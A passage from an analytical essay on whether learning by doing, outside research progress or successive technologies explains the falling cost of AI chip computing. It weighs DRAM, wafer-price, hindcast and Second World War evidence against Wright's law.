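They had no data on costs, so they inferred them from a model in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. In this model, a firm's

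marginal cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8),

where 1.8 means that a 1% rise in price reduces demand by 1.8%. A firm with 36% of the market has a marginal cost equal to 80% of the price, and a firm with 9% has one equal to 95%. "Cost" here is the cost of making one more chip minus the value of the experience gained by making it. The model thus allows for firms that sell at a loss at first to learn faster, as the Boston Consulting Group recommended.

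The learning rate averaged 20%, ranging from 10% to 27% across product types in the main estimates. Firms also learned from each other's production, about a third as much per chip as from their own, whether or not the other company was in the same country. Since the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, firms learned more in total from others' production than from their own.

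Experience with one generation of DRAM meaningfully affected the cost of the next in only two of seven cases. When the 64K generation arrived, seven firms with no DRAM experience entered the market and five existing producers left, which would be surprising if experience with earlier generations were a great advantage.

These results are fairly good evidence of learning within a generation, though the evidence is weaker for the later chips. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend to one version of the model, to allow for costs that fall regardless of output, the average learning rate only dropped to 18%. But the rate fell to about 1% for the 1M generation and 7% for the 16M, and rose to 32% for the 4M. The data couldn't clearly separate experience from time for those chips. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM, finds less learning after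 allowing for firms that make several products at once. It also finds that learning is strongest early in a product's life, as the arithmetic of yield would suggest.

The weak carry-over of experience between generations is a serious problem for applying Wright's law to GPUs, because most of the growth in GPU performance per dollar comes from new generations. If most experience is lost when a product is replaced, it can explain why a chip gets cheaper to make during its few years on the market, but not why its successor offers twice the performance per dollar.

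### Evidence from contract chip factories

DRAM makers design and manufacture a standard product, whereas NVIDIA designs its GPUs and pays other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) studies chip designers that outsource manufacturing in this way. In 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, these designers reported how many wafers they had bought, at what price and from which country. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers made for companies without their own factories and excludes memory chips.

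Because the survey doesn't identify individual factories, Goldberg and colleagues treat each country as a single manufacturer. This is reasonable for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but less so elsewhere. Like Irwin and Klenow, they infer costs from prices with a model of competition. The learning rate they find depends heavily on whose experience counts:

| Experience in the model | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
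|---|---|---|
| The country's own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6% to 5.4% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3% to 18.1% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4% to 27.9% |

A "technology" here is roughly a process node. In the broadest version of the model, a wafer of another technology counts 18% as much as one of the same technology, and a foreign wafer of the same technology counts 14% as much as a domestic one. But there are so many foreign wafers that together they probably contribute more than a country's own.

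The prices of 90 nm wafers show why the estimates differ. Taiwanese and Japanese manufacturers started early at high prices, which then fell fast. Chinese manufacturers entered later at a much lower price, which fell slowly. If only a country's own output counts, China seems to have learned very little. If foreign output counts too, Chinese manufacturers could start at a low price because they had already benefited from what others had learned.

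This reading is plausible but not certain, because a low starting price could also reflect lower wages, lower quality or subsidies. Goldberg and colleagues control for wages, observable quality and any subsidy that stayed constant, but say they can't rule out a temporary subsidy for new production. They think such a subsidy is unlikely to fully explain the low starting price, because latecomers in other countries also entered at lower prices.

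The 0.18 is the result in this study that most supports the view that production drives progress. It means that experience carries over between technologies, contrary to most of the DRAM results. Goldberg and colleagues point out that making older chips has helped TSMC to make the most advanced ones. However, their model gives every technology its own baseline cost, so it can show that experienced manufacturers make new chips more cheaply than inexperienced ones, but not that experience brought the new technology into existence.

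Some of the learning between countries may not be learning by doing, either. ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print circuits onto wafers. If it develops a better machine and sells it to several manufacturers, costs fall in all their countries at once, and the model counts this as a spillover. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may reflect learning in general rather than learning by doing specifically.

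They also find signs that manufacturers consider future learning when they set prices. If manufacturers had ignored it, the typical price would have been about 9% higher in Taiwan and 2% higher in Japan.

People who credit production have a good answer to the problem of generations, which is that sales pay for the research and equipment behind the next chip. Lafond and colleagues mention a related argument that experience leads firms to expect more production, which gives them a reason to invest in research. On this account, selling millions of H100s helped bring about Blackwell even if little of what the factories learned carried over. This claim is about the whole industry rather than learning in factories, so studies of wafer prices can't confirm it.

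### The learning rate implied by AI chip sales

Applying the law to AI chips requires two growth rates. If performance per dollar grows by a factor *P* each year and cumulative production by a factor *G*, then *b* = ln P / ln G. Cost here is measured per unit of computing speed rather than per chip.

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It counts capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. With performance per dollar growing 49% a year, *b* is ln 1.49 / ln 3.3, or 0.334, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.334), or about 21%. This learning rate is calculated from Epoch AI's figures and is not an estimate Epoch AI has published.

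The result is close to the 20% for memory chips and the 22% for wafers, but the uncertainty is wide. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's analysis, gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the growth factor. Pairing opposite ends of that interval and the one for performance per dollar (36% to 66%) gives learning rates from 14% to 30%.

The 3.3 is also not quite right for the formula, which uses the growth rate of the cumulative total. Epoch AI fitted it to the computing power sold each quarter, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. The two grow at the same rate only if sales have grown steadily for a long time, and they haven't. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that sales of new capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When sales growth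 slows, growth in the total slows later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024.

Using 3 instead of 3.3 gives a learning rate of 22%, and using 2.5 gives 26%. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. FP16 performance per dollar among NVIDIA's data-center GPUs has grown 41% a year since 2007. Together, these figures imply a similar learning rate of 25% over a longer period, although the two periods don't match.

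The timing fits the law less well than the averages do. Sales grew fastest in 2023, yet performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024. It then improved much faster, while sales growth slowed. The gains from experience may appear only when the next generation of chips comes out, and three years are too few to test that. Still, neither half of the period matches the steady 21%. Cheaper computing also leads people to buy more of it, which may explain some of the relationship.

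### What to count as experience

The 21% figure measures experience by the amount of computing power sold, which makes some sense. Wright compared the cost of airplanes with the number of airplanes, so one might compare the cost of computing power with the amount sold. Comparing the price of a GPU with the number of GPUs sold would not show computing getting cheaper, because the price of a data-center GPU has risen by about 15% a year.

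But measuring experience by computing power sold counts faster chips twice, once as better value and once as more experience. If NVIDIA sold the same number of chips at the same price every year, and university research made each year's chips 49% faster, performance per dollar and computing power sold would both grow by 49% a year. The formula would give a learning rate of 50%, even though production had nothing to do with the improvement.

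This effect is sizable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. About half of the growth in computing power, measured in doublings, therefore came from better performance per chip, which is what the law is supposed to explain.

Counting GPUs avoids the problem. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about 0.8 million data-center GPUs in 2022, 1.3 million in 2023 and 3.8 million in 2024, and its spending and price data imply roughly 4.5 million more in 2025. The total sold since the start of 2022 therefore grew from 0.8 million at the end of that year to about 10.4 million three years later, or 2.4-fold a year, which implies a learning rate of 27%.

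But a count that starts in 2022 leaves out the data-center GPUs NVIDIA had been selling since 2007. If it had sold 2 million before 2022 (a number chosen only for illustration), the total would have grown 1.65-fold a year, and the implied learning rate would be 43%. Leaving out early sales matters less when counting computing power instead of chips, because old chips were so slow. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the total computing power even if no chip ever wore out.

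A factory's engineers learn by making wafers, and they learn about as much from a wafer of slow chips as from a wafer of fast ones. Published counts of AI wafers are scarce, but the *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of AI progress, projects the total area of AI chips produced each year. Over four years, that area rises from the equivalent of 3 million H100-sized chips to 25 million, or 1.7-fold a year, while the computing power produced rises 2.3-fold a year. If cumulative area also grew 1.7-fold a year, the implied learning rate would be 41%.

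The broadest choice is to count every transistor ever made. The machines and methods used to make GPUs come from an industry that has spent decades making processors, memory and phone chips, and the spillovers found by Goldberg and colleagues suggest that some of this experience is relevant. The total would grow more slowly because it includes a long history and many other products. If it grew at an assumed 40% a year, the implied learning rate would be 56%.

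| What counts as experience | Assumed growth a year | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power | 3.3-fold | 21% |
| NVIDIA data-center GPUs sold since 2022 | 2.4-fold | 27% |
| Area of AI chips (forecast) | 1.7-fold | 41% |
| All transistors (illustrative) | 1.4-fold | 56% |

All four rows use the same 49% growth in performance per dollar, so a count that grows more slowly gives a larger improvement per doubling. The similarity between the 21% and the 20% for DRAM therefore means little, because Irwin and Klenow counted chips within one generation, while the 21% is based on computing power across several generations.

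A collapse in AI chip sales would soon bring progress almost to a halt if AI computing power is the right measure of the industry's experience, but it would matter less if all transistors count, because phones and laptops would go on adding to that experience. A single learning rate can't show which measure is right, and I know of no measurement of AI chips that does.

### Prices and costs

Wright's law describes the cost of making something, but the GPU record consists of prices. Costs and prices can change by different amounts because the seller decides how much of any saving to pass on.

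NVIDIA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from about 57% in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to about 75% two years later. If the margin on its data-center GPUs rose in the same way, their production costs fell from 43% to 25% of their price. The cost of producing computing power would then have fallen faster than its price, so prices would understate the learning from making more chips. But part of the rise in the margin probably came from selling more data-center chips and relatively fewer gaming cards, so prices may understate the learning by less than these figures suggest.

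NVIDIA may not have passed on all the savings from making more H100s. By Epoch AI's estimates, it had sold about 0.9 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2023 and 3.6 million a year later, or almost two more doublings. At a 20% learning rate, the cost of making one should have fallen by about 35%. Epoch AI's price for the chip fell by only 13% between 2023 and 2025, or about 20% after inflation. Either production costs fell less than the law predicts or NVIDIA kept some of the savings, and we can't tell which from prices alone.

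Google's TPUs give some idea of how much margins affect performance per dollar. Epoch AI prices TPUs near cost, and at those prices the TPU v6e offers 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB200. If NVIDIA earned a 75% margin on the GB200, selling it at cost would quadruple its performance per dollar, more than enough to close the gap. This pricing method can also distort the trend, because when Google buys more TPUs and fewer NVIDIA GPUs, the average performance per dollar in Epoch AI's series rises even if no factory has become better at making chips.

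Those who rely on price data reply that high margins attract competitors, who bring prices back toward costs. This happened in DRAM, where a single firm often launched a new generation and up to 20 others followed. In Irwin and Klenow's model, replacing a monopoly with ten equal firms would cut the price by 53% even if costs did not change. Price would end up close to cost, but anyone who estimated learning from prices alone during the decline would overestimate it.

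AI chips have been slower to follow this pattern. DRAM chips from different makers are nearly interchangeable, but much AI software relies on NVIDIA's CUDA, which makes switching expensive. NVIDIA still supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power. But Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. If competition cut NVIDIA's margin from 75% to 50%, its customers would get a one-time doubling of performance per dollar.

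Changes in margins can't explain the long-run trend. Growth of 41% a year for 18 years multiplies performance per dollar by more than 400, while even eliminating a 75% margin would multiply it by only four. Margins matter much more over the three years used to estimate the 21% learning rate. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in that time, and an increase in margin from 57% to 75% is enough to raise a price by a factor of 1.7.

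## The case that time and research do the work, and how the two explanations were tested

The 21% learning rate calculated for AI chips in the previous section would be the same even if making chips had no effect on their cost, because any two steady growth rates yield a learning rate. People who credit research and outside progress say that many published experience curves have this flaw. Several research groups have tried to separate the two explanations, using records of dozens of products and, in one case, the American war economy of the 1940s.

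### Why steady growth always produces an experience curve

According to Lafond and colleagues, Sahal was the first to point this out, in 1979. Suppose that a product's cost falls at a constant rate *m* while its cumulative production grows at a constant rate *g*, for unrelated reasons:

c(t) = c₀e^(−mt) and x(t) = x₀e^(gt).

To see how cost relates to production, solve the second equation for time, which gives t = (1/g) ln(x/x₀), and put the result into the first:

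c = c₀e^(−(m/g) ln(x/x₀)) = c₀(x/x₀)^(−m/g).

This is Wright's law with *b* = *m*/*g*, a result known as Sahal's identity. A graph of log cost against log cumulative production would be a straight line even if every saving came from better machines that the manufacturer bought from another industry.

Conversely, if Wright's law is true and cumulative production grows at a constant rate *g*, cost falls at the constant rate *bg*. Someone who plots cost against time then sees a smooth exponential trend and may conclude that production doesn't matter. As long as both rates stay constant, no amount of data on costs and production can show which explanation is right.

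Real data come close to this. The table compares *m*/*g* with the value of *b* that Lafond and colleagues measured directly for three technologies. The rates are in logarithms, so 0.498 for transistors means their cost fell about 39% a year.

| Product | Years of data | *m* | *g* | *m*/*g* | Measured *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Hard disks | 19 | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
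| Solar modules | 41 | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Their data on milk show how misleading the ratio can be. Over 78 years, a measure of performance in milk production improved by 2% a year, while cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year. The measured *b* is 2.6, which implies a learning rate of 83%, about four times what Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips. Dairy farmers are unlikely to learn that much more from practice than chip engineers do. More likely, breeding, feed and machinery improved at a moderate pace while cumulative production grew slowly, so the calculated improvement per doubling is large.

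One might hope that ups and downs in production would break the tie, but adding up past output smooths most of them away. Suppose that a factory's output has grown by 50% a year for a long time. Its cumulative production is then three times its latest yearly output. If output suddenly stops growing, cumulative production still rises by 33% the next year instead of 50%. Lafond and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where production grows at an average rate *g* with random fluctuations:

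variation in the growth of cumulative production ≈ variation in the growth of production × √tanh(g/2),

where "variation" means the standard deviation from year to year. For a product that grows by about 10% a year, the square root is 0.22, so more than three-quarters of the variation disappears. For one that grows as fast as transistors did, it is about 0.53. Fast growth preserves more of the variation because recent output makes up more of the total.

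### How outside progress inflates the learning rate

The economist William Nordhaus worked out what happens when both explanations are partly true. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), he argues that the usual method then gives too much credit to learning. His model has two equations. Cost falls for two reasons, outside progress at rate *h* and learning at rate *bg*:

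m = h + bg.

Production grows for two reasons as well. Buyers respond to lower prices, and demand also grows by itself at rate *z*, for instance because people get richer:

g = εm + z.

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. The model assumes that price moves in line with cost. Putting each equation into the other gives

m = (h + bz) / (1 − εb) and g = (εh + z) / (1 − εb).

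A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production measures *m*/*g*, which is

β = (h + bz) / (εh + z).

This equals the true *b* only if *h* is zero. Nordhaus (2011) gives an example in an earlier summary of the paper. Suppose ε is 1, demand grows by 4% a year on its own, and outside progress lowers costs by 1% a year. If there is no learning, β is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, so the researcher reports a learning rate of 13% when the true rate is zero. If the true *b* is 0.25, which is a learning rate of 16%, the measured β is 0.4, which is a learning rate of 24%.

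Subtracting *b* from β gives the size of the error:

β − b = h(1 − εb) / (εh + z).

The error is positive whenever there is outside progress and εb is less than 1. If εb reached 1, each fall in cost would raise demand enough to cause another fall at least as large, and the model would have no steady growth rate.

The formula also shows how elastic demand affects the estimate. If demand doesn't grow by itself (*z* = 0) and there is no learning (*b* = 0), β is 1/ε. With an elasticity of 2, the researcher would find a learning rate of 29%, even though outside progress made the product cheaper and the lower price caused all the growth in production. The error arises even when demand doesn't respond to price. In Nordhaus's example with no learning, setting ε to zero raises β from 0.2 to 0.25, because output grows more slowly and the same outside progress is spread over fewer doublings.

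Both conditions are probably present in AI chips. Nobody knows the elasticity of demand for AI computing, but Irwin and Klenow used 1.8 for memory chips. At that value, a 49% annual improvement in performance per dollar would by itself roughly double the computing power that buyers purchase each year (1.49^1.8 ≈ 2.05). Falling prices would then account for a large part of the 3.3-fold annual growth, whereas the 21% learning rate is calculated on the assumption that this growth causes prices to fall.

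The obvious remedy is to add a time trend to the statistical model and estimate *h* and *b* together. Nordhaus tried this with data on the productivity of American business from 1948 to 2007. With cumulative output alone, *b* was 0.28. When he added time, *b* rose to 2.15, a learning rate of 77%. To fit the data, the time trend would then have to push costs up by about 7% a year, which makes no economic sense.

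He found the same instability in 34 industries. When he left time out, only four had a *b* between 0 and 0.5, the range he considers plausible. The estimates with and without a time trend had a correlation of 0.009, so knowing one was useless for predicting the other. The underlying problem is multicollinearity. When two possible causes rise together almost perfectly, small random variations in the data determine how much of the effect the model attributes to each. Multicollinearity probably also explains why Irwin and Klenow's learning rates for later memory chips changed erratically when they added a time trend.

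These results cast more doubt on the estimates of learning than on the idea of learning. Data on whole industries can measure it only crudely, because each industry makes many different products. Nordhaus accepts that experience improves productivity, and his algebra can be used to calculate the correct learning rate if the rate of outside progress is known, but that rate is hard to determine.

### Research as the cause

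Economists use a time trend to represent everything that lowers costs independently of the industry's own cumulative output. Nordhaus lists research and development, fundamental inventions, economies of scale, and knowledge from other industries. Westfold objected that time can't lower costs by itself, but using a time trend doesn't require claiming that it does.

The effects of research can also be mistaken for learning from production. *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* (Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, 2000) examines 221 specialty chemicals made by one large company, using the company's detailed records of costs and research. Costs were most closely related to production experience for products on which the company had launched specific improvement projects, especially research into the manufacturing process. But production experience had generally not prompted that research or supplied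 the ideas for it.

They argue that managers direct research toward the products they expect to sell most. Research that saves $1 per unit is worth $1 million a year if the company expects to sell a million units a year, but only $1,000 if it expects to sell a thousand. The products with the highest expected sales are mostly those that have already sold well, so their costs fall just as they would if workers had improved with practice.

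If this explanation is right, expected sales matter more than past sales. A company that expects demand to boom would start its research before it has made many units, and an experienced company in a shrinking market would have little reason to improve. That fits chip design quite well, since NVIDIA has to pay for a new GPU's development before it sells any. But the evidence comes from a single chemical company, whose engineers were mostly making existing products more cheaply, whereas NVIDIA's engineers design new ones.

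Funk and Magee found that technologies can improve considerably before commercial production begins. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, conclude that production experience can't be the main driver in that period, though it may contribute later. Earlier work by Lafond, Farmer and other colleagues cites a study by Magee and co-authors that used patents to measure experience and found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where yearly patenting did not grow exponentially. Patents are a rough measure of experience, but under Wright's law costs should have fallen as unevenly as experience grew.

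The best-known evidence on chip research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. They estimated that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. The number required grew by about 7% a year over four decades, while the number of transistors per chip kept doubling at a roughly constant rate.

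This supports the view that research drives progress, but it weakens the case that the trend will continue regardless of what the industry does. If each doubling takes more researchers than the last, progress would slow without growth in research effort. Research effort is also a third variable to consider alongside time and production, and it has grown exponentially. Sahal's identity therefore applies to it as well, and plotting the cost of transistors against cumulative research could also give a fairly straight line.

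### Two hindcasts

If past costs fit every explanation, one can still ask which gives better forecasts. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, assembled yearly data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, from beer and chemicals to DRAM and transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They compared six formulas:

| Formula | What cost depends on |
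|---|---|
| Exponential time trend | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production a year earlier |
| Goddard | This year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative production and this year's production |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time |

To run a hindcast, they picked a past year, fitted each formula to the data before it, and forecast the cost in every later year. They repeated this for every possible starting year. The error was the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the actual cost, so a forecast of double the actual cost counted as much as a forecast of half of it.

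Wright's law forecast costs best, with the time trend close behind. The gap between them widened over longer horizons, where it was borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula, which attributes falling costs to economies of scale, was clearly worse for short-term forecasts. Nagy and colleagues take this as a sign that cumulative production contains information that yearly production lacks. But Goddard's formula wasn't much worse overall, so scale may matter too.

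The Nordhaus formula, which allows for both learning and outside progress, is arguably the most realistic of the six. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the final comparison. Multicollinearity was again the problem, because the data held too little information to separate the effects of time and production, and the formula's weights for them were therefore arbitrary.

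The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas. Knowing how erratic a product's costs have been therefore helps in forecasting its price far more than choosing the right formula does.

Wright's law also had an advantage because it predicts cost from cumulative production, and the hindcast used actual production figures for the years being forecast. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, and errors in that prediction could easily cancel the law's narrow lead.

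Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test on 51 technologies, most of them from the same database. They made forecasts from just five yearly changes in cost, up to 20 years ahead, and again treated future production as known. Instead of fitting a line to the levels of cost and production, they related each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative production. They also worked out how large the errors should be. For the time trend,

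expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/n),

where τ is the number of years ahead, *n* is the number of yearly changes in the data, and *K* measures how much those changes vary. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from having estimated the trend from limited data, and it grows with the square of the horizon because a slightly wrong slope takes the forecast further off course every year.

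For transistors, *K* is 0.24. A ten-year forecast based on 37 yearly changes would typically be off by a factor of about 2.4, compared with an expected fall in cost of nearly 150-fold. With only five yearly changes, the typical error would be a factor of 3.7, and most of the expected squared error would come from the poorly estimated trend. Real errors are somewhat larger, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The same formula gives reason for caution about AI chips, because the spending-weighted data for them cover less than three years.

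For Wright's law, the second term changes:

expected squared error = σ²(τ + (τ²/n) × F), with F = g²(future) / (s² + g²(past)).

Here σ measures the variation in cost that production does not explain, *g* is the average growth rate of cumulative production in the period concerned, and *s* is the standard deviation of its past growth. If production has grown steadily and continues at the same rate, *s* is zero and *F* is 1, so the formula is the same as for the time trend. If growth has varied a lot, *F* is smaller, and Wright's law, if true, should forecast better. For example, if average growth is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.3, *F* is one-half.

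Cumulative transistor production grew steadily, at an average rate of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so *F* was 0.96 if growth stayed at its average. The result for hard disks was about the same. Even decades of data on these technologies therefore give forecasters very little information for separating the two explanations.

As one would expect from these numbers, Wright's law forecast slightly better overall, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Which law did better varied among hardware technologies. Production explained slightly more of the variation in transistor costs than time did (unexplained variation σ of 0.23 against *K* of 0.24), but time explained more for hard disks (*K* of 0.31 against σ of 0.36).

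Not every hindcast has found the two explanations so close. Lafond and colleagues note that Alberth (2008) found experience curves far superior to a time trend. Their own sample has a bias that may favor Wright's law, because the database consists of experience curves that earlier researchers had chosen to publish. They also left out the technologies that would have been most informative, those whose production wasn't growing. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) observe in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies that extrapolated trends, that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

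### A test from the Second World War

A better test needs production that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used American military production during the Second World War. Defense spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. The armed forces ordered what the war required, and they put fast delivery ahead of price under their procurement rules. Orders later leveled off and fell, so production did not follow the smooth exponential path that makes the effects of time and experience impossible to separate.

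Ford, for example, began making the M-20 armored car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak. Yet the hours of labor per car kept falling, roughly in line with the cumulative number built. If economies of scale had been responsible, the hours should have risen when output fell.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer collected three sets of data. One gives the hours of labor per unit for 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles, including figures from Ford's archives. Another gives the cost of 523 military products at two dates, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third consists of contract prices for branches of the War Department. For each set, they estimated

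monthly change in log cost = −a − b × monthly change in log cumulative production,

where *a* is the part of the decline that happens regardless of experience. The table gives their results, with the values of *b* converted into learning rates.

| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor per unit, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
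| Cost per unit, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 12% | 7% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes, as its earlier version did, that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally. Adding a time trend lowered the learning rate in all three datasets, as Nordhaus's algebra predicts, but experience remained important. Once the model included time and experience, the current rate of production made almost no difference.

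The contract prices are the weakest part of the evidence. With only seven series, neither experience nor time was statistically significant when the model included just those two. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared in these data but remained in the labor data. They also had to guess how much of each product the industry had made before the war. Under other guesses, the share attributed to time was often larger, but it stayed below about 70% unless the guesses were implausible.

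The average also covers large differences between products. Prices rose in the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, which factories were already mass-producing before the war. The researchers left that branch out of their main estimate. In their policy advice, they therefore expect extra demand to lower costs only for products that have a record of getting cheaper with experience.

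Other studies of the same war effort have questioned how much workers learned. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite Thompson's finding that investment in equipment accounted for much of the apparent learning in the Liberty cargo ships. They also cite Mishina's study of Boeing's Seattle plant, where productivity stopped rising once the company cut back production of the B-17 bomber. That contradicts Wright's law, because cumulative production was still growing. However, the B-17 plant was not typical of the larger dataset.

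The wartime study separates the effect of a product's own cumulative output from everything else, but it doesn't separate production from research, because Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no monthly research data for individual products. Savings from research would appear in the model as an effect of experience if companies did more research on the products they made most of, and as an effect of time if scientists improved all products at a similar pace.

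### From warplanes to chips

If AI chips followed the wartime pattern, the learning rate of 21% would be too high. If half of the improvement in performance per dollar came from outside progress, *b* would fall from 0.334 to 0.167, and the learning rate would fall to about 11%. The shares from the three wartime datasets give a range of 9% to 14%. These numbers are only a rough guide because the two industries differ in important ways.

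The biggest difference is that most of the wartime factories mass-produced a fixed design, while NVIDIA keeps bringing out new ones. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to industries that do this. The wartime evidence is therefore mainly about how quickly an H100 gets cheaper to make, not how NVIDIA developed Blackwell. The chemical data in the hindcasts have the same limitation, since a ton of ethylene is the same product every year.

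Transistors, DRAM and hard disks resemble GPUs more closely, because their makers introduced one generation after another. But they are only a few of the dozens of cases, and their production grew too steadily for us to learn much about causes. Goldberg and colleagues' study of wafer prices (2026) is newer and more direct. It compares manufacturers that had different amounts of experience at the same time, and a single industry-wide trend can't explain differences between them. However, some of the learning it finds may not come from production, and it measures the cost of a wafer rather than the performance of the chips on it.

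The AI boom resembles the war in that demand jumped for reasons that had little to do with falling prices. Chip sales grew fastest in 2023, when performance per dollar was improving only slowly. So Nordhaus's worry that falling prices cause production to grow seems less serious for the start of the boom than for most industries in normal times.

So far, though, the boom is hardly better than four decades of transistor production for separating the effect of experience from that of time, because sales have only gone up. Epoch AI's estimates of NVIDIA's yearly GPU sales from 2022 to 2025 imply an *F* of about 0.95 in the formula above, assuming that average growth continues. Adding an illustrative 2 million GPUs from earlier years hardly changes this value.

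Research has also grown along with sales. A new GPU takes years to design, so NVIDIA must have begun work on Blackwell before it had made most of the H100s it sold during the boom. If Blackwell was better because NVIDIA expected large sales, as Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's account suggests, a model based on past production would be wrong about the cause.

Prices are also a much poorer guide to costs than they were in the war. The government could renegotiate contracts later and generally allowed manufacturers profits of 5% to 13%, so prices stayed close to production costs. NVIDIA's margins are much higher and have changed a good deal during the boom.

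A slump in AI chip sales would be more informative than further growth, especially if chip makers maintained their research spending. If performance per dollar kept rising at its old rate for several years, production could hardly be the main cause. If it slowed while research continued, the case for Wright's law would be much stronger. The first year or two would provide little evidence for either explanation, because the next generation of chips would already be in development when sales fell.

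## The case that a new technology takes over when the old one slows

Experience and research can improve a technology only until it reaches its limits. Vacuum tubes eventually stopped getting smaller, yet computers kept getting cheaper because engineers switched to transistors. People who explain falling computing prices by such switches expect more of them, so a slowdown in today's chips would not convince them that computing is about to stop getting cheaper.

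### How a chain of S-curves can look like an exponential

The management consultant Richard Foster popularized the S-curve in a 1986 book. His version plots a technology's performance against the effort companies have put into it, rather than against time, so the curve flattens when even heavy spending improves performance only a little.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) collects several explanations for the flattening. Foster thought maturing might be an innate feature of every technology. Sahal blamed limits of scale or complexity, and Fleming thought engineers run out of useful new ways to combine the parts they have. Golder and Tellis suggested that a technology can also stop improving because people abandon it. In that case the flattening results from the successor's arrival, so a forecaster can't use it as an early warning.

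The successor often starts worse, because engineers have spent decades refining the old technology and the factories and tools around it. It survives if some customers want something the old one can't offer. Early transistors were expensive and couldn't handle much power, but makers of hearing aids bought them because they were small and drained batteries slowly. Sood and colleagues cite Levinthal's argument that a technology can improve sharply when it moves to a market where buyers have different priorities and more money is available for research. GPUs made such a move from games to AI.

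A simple example shows how this can produce steady growth. Suppose that technologies A, B and C can reach at most 10, 100 and 1,000 units of performance per dollar. Each follows a logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve:

performance = ceiling / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − m))),

where *t* is the year and *m* is the year in which the technology reaches half its ceiling. Let *m* be 10 for A, 20 for B and 30 for C. The last two columns show what happens if C comes ten years late.

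| Year | A | B | C | Best available | C, ten years late | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 50 | 0.0 | 50 |
| 25 | 10 | 92 | 76 | 92 | 0.6 | 92 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 500 | 6.7 | 99 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 924 | 924 | 76 | 100 |

If C is on time, the best available performance rises from 5 to 50 to 500, which is tenfold per decade, or 26% a year. Growth is uneven in between, with less than a twofold rise from year 10 to year 15 and more than a fivefold rise in the next five years. Real data are scattered enough that a straight line on a logarithmic chart would still fit fairly well.

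If C arrives late, the best available performance rises by only 8% between years 25 and 35. Growth resumes once C takes over, but performance stays at a tenth of what the old trend would have given unless later successors arrive early.

The two "best available" columns are identical up to year 25. A forecaster who knew only those numbers would predict about 920 units for year 35 in both cases, which would be nine times too high if C was late. The delay is visible by year 25 only in C itself, which offers 76 units if it is on time and 0.6 if it is late. Forecasters may therefore learn more from the state of technologies that hardly anyone would buy yet than from the record of the leading ones.

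### Kurzweil's chart and its updates

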